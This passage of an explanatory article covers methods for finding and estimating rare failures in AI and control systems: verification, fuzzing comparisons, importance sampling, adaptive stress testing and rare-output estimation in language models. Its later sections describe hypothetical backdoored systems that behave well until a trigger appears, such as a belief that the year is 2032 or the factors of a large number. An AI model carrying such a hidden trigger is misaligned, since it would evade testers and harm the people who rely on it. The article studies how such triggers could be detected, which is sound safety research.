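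Their definition requires certainty, so it doesn't suit some random environments. If a strong gust could make a drone crash under any policy, no state is safe, so the policy can have no bugs under this definition. Even a policy that raised the risk of a crash from 0.01% to 50% would have none. The method by Pranger and colleagues would detect this increase because it compares probabilities.

### When nobody can write the requirement

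The oracles above all start from a short condition, such as touching lava. For a general-purpose AI system, developers would like to exclude every catastrophic action, which is much harder to define. There are three main approaches to improving such a system's worst-case behaviour:

- Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause failures and trains the system on them. It does nothing about failures that the search misses.
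- Verification tries to prove that no input causes a failure.
- Transparency examines the system's internal computation on ordinary inputs, to predict when it would behave badly. The idea is that training cannot make a part of the network competent if that part is never active in training, so deliberate harm would have to use parts that are active on ordinary inputs. This argument does not cover blunders like the one that $h_2$ causes in the braking policy.

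A serious objection to verification is that a proof needs a formal specification, and nobody can write one that captures everything people want from an AI system. Even the braking policy has this problem. It meets its written requirement on every approach to a stationary obstacle but still rolls into the obstacle.

One reply is to train a model of a human overseer's judgement and use it as the specification. The developer needs this model only for verification, so it can be much slower and more thorough than the system it evaluates. But the model may itself be wrong, and the verifier may have to query it an enormous number of times. Developers could also start with narrow questions that they can specify, then use the verified system to help judge slightly harder ones, though an error at an early step could affect all the later ones.

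Another approach gives an imaginary adversary more freedom than any real user has, such as the ability to set the network's internal values directly. If a checker finds that even this adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, no real input can either, provided the adversary's options include everything that real inputs can produce. The checker still has to recognise a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes a checker that can do this, but the researchers concede that they do not know how to build one with the properties they need.

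These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. It is weakest for limited requirements, such as a rule that a payment system never transfers more than the approved amount. It also applies to the search methods, because a tool cannot search for a failure that its oracle does not detect.

### How the score can reverse a ranking

Even if two tools use the same oracle, the better one may depend on how a study counts. Mehta and colleagues compared AIProbe with the fuzzers MDPFuzz and CureFuzz. The table shows the average number of failures for three of their tasks, with the number of distinct failures in brackets:

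| Task | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | AIProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 183 (9) | 268 (17) | 54 (54) |
| Flappy Bird | 12,000 (3,125) | 1,492 (1,377) | 7,992 (7,277) |
| Lava | 2,212 (2,160) | 214,311 (213,585) | 6,815 (6,776) |

AIProbe finds the fewest failures in total on collision avoidance but the most distinct ones. On Flappy Bird, it finds more than MDPFuzz only when duplicates are excluded. CureFuzz finds the most on Lava by either count, but the agent may not be at fault in any of these failures, since every one that AIProbe found there came from an impossible task.

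The budgets also differed, since AIProbe ran 10,000 tasks per random seed while the fuzzers had 12 hours and ran many more. CureFuzz's lead on Lava may therefore reflect the number of tests rather than how well it chose them. The collision avoidance counts are doubtful too, because Mehta and colleagues report 54 failures for AIProbe in one part of the paper but about 263 agent errors and 25 impossible tasks in another.

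Changing the time limit can have the same effect. Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor took 76 minutes, including training, to find a failure for the humanoid, while random testing took 77 hours. With a one-hour limit, the predictor would find nothing and random testing would find a failure about 1.3% of the time, but with a two-hour limit, the predictor would be much more likely to find one. A fair comparison therefore includes preparation time and shows results at several time limits.

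The time to the first failure is a natural measure when one failure is enough to stop a release, but it varies a lot from run to run. For random testing, its standard deviation is about as large as its mean, so an average over 20 repetitions is typically off by about 22%. An error that large can hide a modest improvement or suggest one that isn't real. Comparing one tool's mean with another's median is also misleading, since the median for random testing is 31% below its mean.

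Before counting a failure, the tester should replay it on the final agent. Betten and colleagues store the starting state and the key that determines all the simulator's random numbers, so the same test always has the same outcome. A pass with one key does not rule out a failure with another, however. Exact replay is not always possible. Mehta and colleagues note that the physics engine in their walking task is not fully deterministic, so an agent's success in one replay does not refute an earlier failure.

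The baseline is the weakest part of many comparisons. A fair baseline is the method a tester would otherwise use, which is often a gradient search or a sweep of the few free inputs rather than random testing.

### What a clean series of random tests shows

Suppose that $N$ independent random tests produce no failure. To find the largest failure probability $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians usually set the chance of missing every failure to 5%:

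$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After 65,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.6 per 100,000 uses. A system used a million times a day could fail 46 times a day and still be within this bound. The braking policy would get through 65,000 tests without a failure about 37% of the time.

The bound holds only if the tests follow the same distribution as the inputs in use and the tester did not choose the policy because it passed. Suppose a developer tests 14 versions, each with a failure rate of exactly $3/N$. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all $N$ tests, so there is a 51% chance that at least one does. If the developer releases that version and reports only that it passed, the bound is misleading. Running new tests on the chosen version would correct this.

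### What a clean directed search shows

A directed search has no such general bound, because its tests are not a random sample. Suppose that Uesato and colleagues' predictor picks each test from 10,000 random conditions. If its ranking is perfect, a pass means that the other 9,999 are safe too, so 100 passes provide as much evidence as a million random tests. But if the predictor has learned the wrong pattern, the same 100 passes could provide less evidence than 100 random tests. The tester usually cannot tell whether the predictor is good, since even a bad one finds no failures when there are none to find.

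Planted failures can help here. Suppose that a tester initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the policy has a failure of a certain kind, and that the search finds 75% of planted failures of this kind. After an empty search, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8} \approx 6\%.$$

If the search finds 10% of the planted failures, the chance falls only to about 18%. The calculation assumes that real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, which may well be too optimistic.

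When a complete solver finishes without finding a failure, it has proved that none exists, but only for the network, input range and environment that the tester described. If it runs out of time first, it has proved nothing. The proof that the braking vehicle never reaches the failing corner assumes a standing obstacle that the vehicle detects at $d = 1$, so it doesn't cover a child running into the road.

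### Importance sampling

A directed search can produce a failure rate if the tester knows how much it favoured each input. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in normal use and $q(x)$ its probability in the search. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if $x$ causes a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability $\mu$ is then

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

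This method, importance sampling, draws inputs from $q$ and weights each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$. For continuous inputs, $p$ and $q$ are probability densities.

On the braking policy, a tester could draw inputs only from the corner where speed is above 0.99 and distance is below 0.01. The corner covers 1/10,000 of the input square, so each failure has a weight of 1/10,000. About 15.3% of the draws fail, which gives the correct probability of 0.0000153. With 1,000 draws, the typical relative error is about 7%. Ordinary random testing needs about 12 million runs for the same precision.

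The method works this well only because $q$ covers the whole failure. If the policy also failed somewhere outside the corner, the tester would never see it. The tester can guard against this by taking a tenth of the draws from the whole square. But if the second failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000, 1,000 draws have only a 0.1% chance of including it. The estimate will almost always be too low, and nothing in the data will indicate a problem. If a draw does hit the second failure, that draw has a weight of 10 and the estimate jumps to about 1%, far above the true value.

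The best possible $q$ would draw failures only, in proportion to their normal probability:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{f(x)\,p(x)}{\mu}.$$

Every draw would then have the weight $\mu$, so a single run would give the exact answer. The tester cannot construct this distribution directly because its formula contains the unknown $\mu$, but can try to approximate it.

### Adaptive stress testing

Researchers at NASA use adaptive stress testing to find a good approximation. The tester trains a second agent that controls the environment, for example the wind or the commands of other pilots, and tries to make the tested system fail in the most likely way. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_T$ the final state and $F$ the set of failure states, the problem is

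$$\max_{x_0, \ldots, x_{T-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in F.$$

The agent receives a reward for choosing likely disturbances, getting closer to a failure and reaching one. It does not need access to the tested system's internals.

Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, used this method on ACAS sXu, a collision-avoidance system for small unmanned aircraft that relies on a lookup table. They counted a failure when aircraft came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other, and their adversary caused this in 97% of its runs. This rate measures the adversary's skill, not the risk of a near-collision in normal flight, which depends on how often pilots give commands like the adversary's.

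They then used importance sampling, drawing disturbances from a distribution shifted towards those the adversary had learned. In a simple runway example with a true failure probability of $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$, ten million samples gave an estimate of $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$. Over many steps, though, the importance weights multiply, and a few runs with huge weights can dominate the estimate.

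*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) therefore replaces importance sampling with a method that starts from a failing run found by the adversary and repeatedly makes a random change to its disturbances. The method rejects a change if the run no longer fails, and usually rejects changes that make the run much less likely. The runs it keeps show how the system tends to fail. To estimate the probability of failure, the method also samples from a series of distributions that lead gradually from ordinary runs to failing ones.

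In the first example, a drone without working altitude control drifts up or down at random by about one metre per second for five seconds, and fails if it drops by more than 15 metres. The most likely way to fail is to drop three metres in each second, which is about $10^{39}$ times more likely than a single 15-metre drop. The true failure probability is about $9.9 \times 10^{-12}$, so random testing would take about 100 billion runs to find the first failure. The new method used about ten million runs and estimated $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$, with a standard error of a factor of 1.8. In the repeated runs, Lipkis and Agogino measured a small bias that they could not yet explain.

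Their second example is closer to a hidden fault. A sign error in a hovering drone's controller creates narrow diagonal corridors in which the drone does not correct its position. Ten million random runs produced no failure, which shows only that the probability of failure is below about 3 in 10 million. The adversary learned within about 10,000 runs to push the drone along the corridors. Both controllers are simple programs, so these results do not show how well the method works on a neural policy with many separate kinds of failure.

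### Estimating a failure rate without finding a failure

Importance sampling still gives an estimate of zero unless it samples at least one failing input. Researchers at the non-profit Alignment Research Center want to estimate failure probabilities even when nobody can find a failing input. Hilton, a researcher there, gives the example of an AI system that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could try to deceive it with fake newspaper articles, but a capable system might notice the inconsistencies.

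Hilton suggests that, instead of producing one convincing fake, the tester could randomise the details that are hard to get right, such as the name of the president, so that the system would treat a few of the resulting articles as real. An estimator could then use the network's structure to calculate how often the trigger occurs, without producing it. The area of the failing triangle in the braking policy is a simple example, since it can be calculated from the weights without test runs. If the estimate is high, developers can train the system to lower it, whereas adversarial training requires failing inputs that somebody has already found.

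*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested early versions of this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model ranked a particular, randomly chosen token as the most likely next token. Each method estimated how often this happened on strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. The tokens were chosen so that the event had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. With that many runs, random sampling would almost never find an input that caused the event.

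They compared four methods:

- The first importance sampling method makes individual input tokens more likely if the gradient indicates that they raise the target's score.
- The second changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target score. It can therefore find combinations, for instance if the target appears only when the last two tokens are equal.
- Quadratic logit decomposition records the values in the model's last hidden layer, splits each record into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part. From $n$ runs, it gets $n^2$ artificial records and counts how many would produce the target.
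- A simple baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

For the braking policy, a thousand random pairs of speed and distance have only a 1.5% chance of containing a failure. Recombining them so that every speed is paired with every distance gives a million pairs. On average about 15 of these fail, which gives the correct failure probability. But this works only if speed and distance are independent. If drivers slow down near obstacles, many of the recombined pairs never occur on the road and the estimate is too high.

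Both importance sampling methods did better overall than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve and random sampling. This was disappointing for the center's larger aim, because the best methods still have to find failing inputs. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to estimate the true probabilities. Even then, the rarest tokens appeared only about four times, so the estimates for those tokens are uncertain by roughly half.

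### Scoring the estimates

Estimates also need a score, and its choice can again change the ranking. For a true probability $\mu$ and an estimate $\hat\mu$, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$D(\mu, \hat\mu) = \frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - \ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - 1.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so an error by a given factor counts as much for a very rare event as for a more common one. It also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate five times too low has a loss of 2.4, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The squared difference of the logarithms would rank them the other way, with losses of 2.6 and 5.3.

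The loss is infinite if the estimate is zero, which happens when importance sampling finds no failure. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula that they fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They propose the loss

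$$\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} (t - \mu)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\, dt,$$

where a small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the result finite for an estimate of zero. The number $\alpha$ determines which errors cost more. Above 1.5, underestimates do, and below 1.5, overestimates do. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator based on multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. On the braking policy, a tester could draw random inputs, keep the half with the highest $g$, replace the rest with slightly altered copies of those kept, and repeat. After 16 rounds, the remaining inputs represent a share of $1/2^{16}$, or one in 65,536, almost exactly the failure probability. This works only if the score used to rank the inputs rises towards the failure. If the tester instead ranked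 the inputs that require braking by how low $y$ is, the search would move away from the corner, as gradient descent did.

The new method applies splitting to the values in the last hidden layer instead of the input. With a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. With a loss that heavily penalizes underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because its errors tend to be overestimates, which may be the better kind of error for a safety audit. The new method depends on a distribution fitted to ordinary hidden values, so its estimate is wrong if rare inputs produce values that this distribution does not describe.

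### Can such estimates work on real systems?

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks and a more general conjecture, which Hilton calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports this for wide feed-forward networks with random weights, where a calculation without any samples was substantially more efficient than random sampling. This is progress on the theory, but these networks are untrained, so they have none of the special structure that might hide a rare failure.

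A former researcher at the center is pessimistic about the whole approach. Suppose a system misbehaves only if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that all three occur together is $8 \times 10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the people who write the prompts, so studying the network may not reveal it.

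The center holds that an estimate only has to be as good as the knowledge contained in the model. Such an estimate may be enough to detect a system that is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm, because the system itself must be able to recognise the opportunity. It is not enough to predict how often ordinary accidents will happen in use.

The critic also describes a trigger, devised by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that would defeat even a perfect estimator. A system could behave well until it receives the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Nobody can yet compute these factors, but the system could check them by multiplication. Any distribution a tester could write down today would give the correct factors a probability of practically zero, so the estimated risk would be practically zero too. That estimate would be correct for that distribution until someone factored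 the number.
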